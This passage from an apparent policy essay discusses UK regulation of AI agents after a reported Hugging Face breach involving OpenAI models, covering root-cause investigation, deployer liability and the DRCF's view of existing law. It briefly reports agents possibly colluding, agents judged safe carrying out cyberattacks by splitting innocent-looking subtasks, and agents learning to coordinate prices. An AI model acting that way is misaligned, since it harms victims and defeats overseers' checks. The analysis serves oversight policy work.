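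They also need to explain causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should ask whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training led to the behaviour. METR admits that severe public findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. This would matter less if companies had a legal duty to let them in.

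Under deployer liability, whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it does. This gives deployers a reason to look for chains that no regulator has thought of. It suits the Hugging Face case, in which one company ran all the agents, but liability was unsettled even there. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability. Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a victim's losses are the same with or without it.

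As with the port's booking queue, liability is harder to assign when five firms together overload the crane. Firms told the DRCF that they want tiers of responsibility and one clearly named party accountable for each agent. A simple rule for the port would be for the five forwarders to share the cost in proportion to their requests, then recover part of it from the model's supplier if a common fault caused the surge. Without a rule like this, the clerks and the crew would bear the cost by default. But compensation comes only after the injury, and only to victims who can find out whose agent was involved.

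### Is existing law enough?

The four regulators in the DRCF (the competition, financial, data protection and communications authorities) agree that existing UK law applies to AI agents. A firm that uses an agent remains responsible for complying with that law, however autonomous the agent is. Their paper isn't a statement of policy, but its reasoning is persuasive for harms that a law already describes. If an agent misleads a customer about a loan, the financial regulator can act without a definition of "agent". *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that the competition authority had already published practical guidance in March for businesses that use agents.

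Many businesses also prefer this approach. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* that organisations the DRCF consulted favoured building on current law over new legislation specific to agents. They wanted more clarity about how the rules apply and how the regulators will coordinate. A new law would also have to define agents, and companies could then design products to fall just outside the definition.

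Others read the same paper as evidence of a problem. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that systems that trigger several sets of duties at once expose gaps in regulation designed sector by sector. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz make the more fundamental objection that agents that are safe alone may not be safe together. They cite research in which agents judged safe carried out cyberattacks by sharing out subtasks that each looked innocent. They welcome the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the first framework to acknowledge risks from interacting agents, but consider it only part of what is needed.

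The DRCF concedes much of this. It notes in its paper that harm can arise across a network of agents that each look benign, which makes the harm hard to detect or attribute, and that agents may learn to coordinate prices without being told to. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises a later DRCF post in similar terms.

The defenders of existing law are mostly right about responsibility after harm, at least where one firm's agent caused it, but their case is weaker on prevention. In the battery example, a firm could comply with data protection, financial, communications and competition law while the container sat in the wrong bay. The Health and Safety Executive, which is mainly responsible for workplace safety in Britain, isn't a member of the forum and would normally have no reason to examine a program that shortens invoices.

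A new agency for all AI agents would have trouble matching what existing regulators know about payments, cranes and aircraft. A simpler change would be to give one existing regulator the lead for each deployment that can cause physical harm, with the power to demand records from the other domains. For the port, that would be the safety regulator, because the worst outcome of a wrong label is an injury in the yard, regardless of which office the mistake began in.
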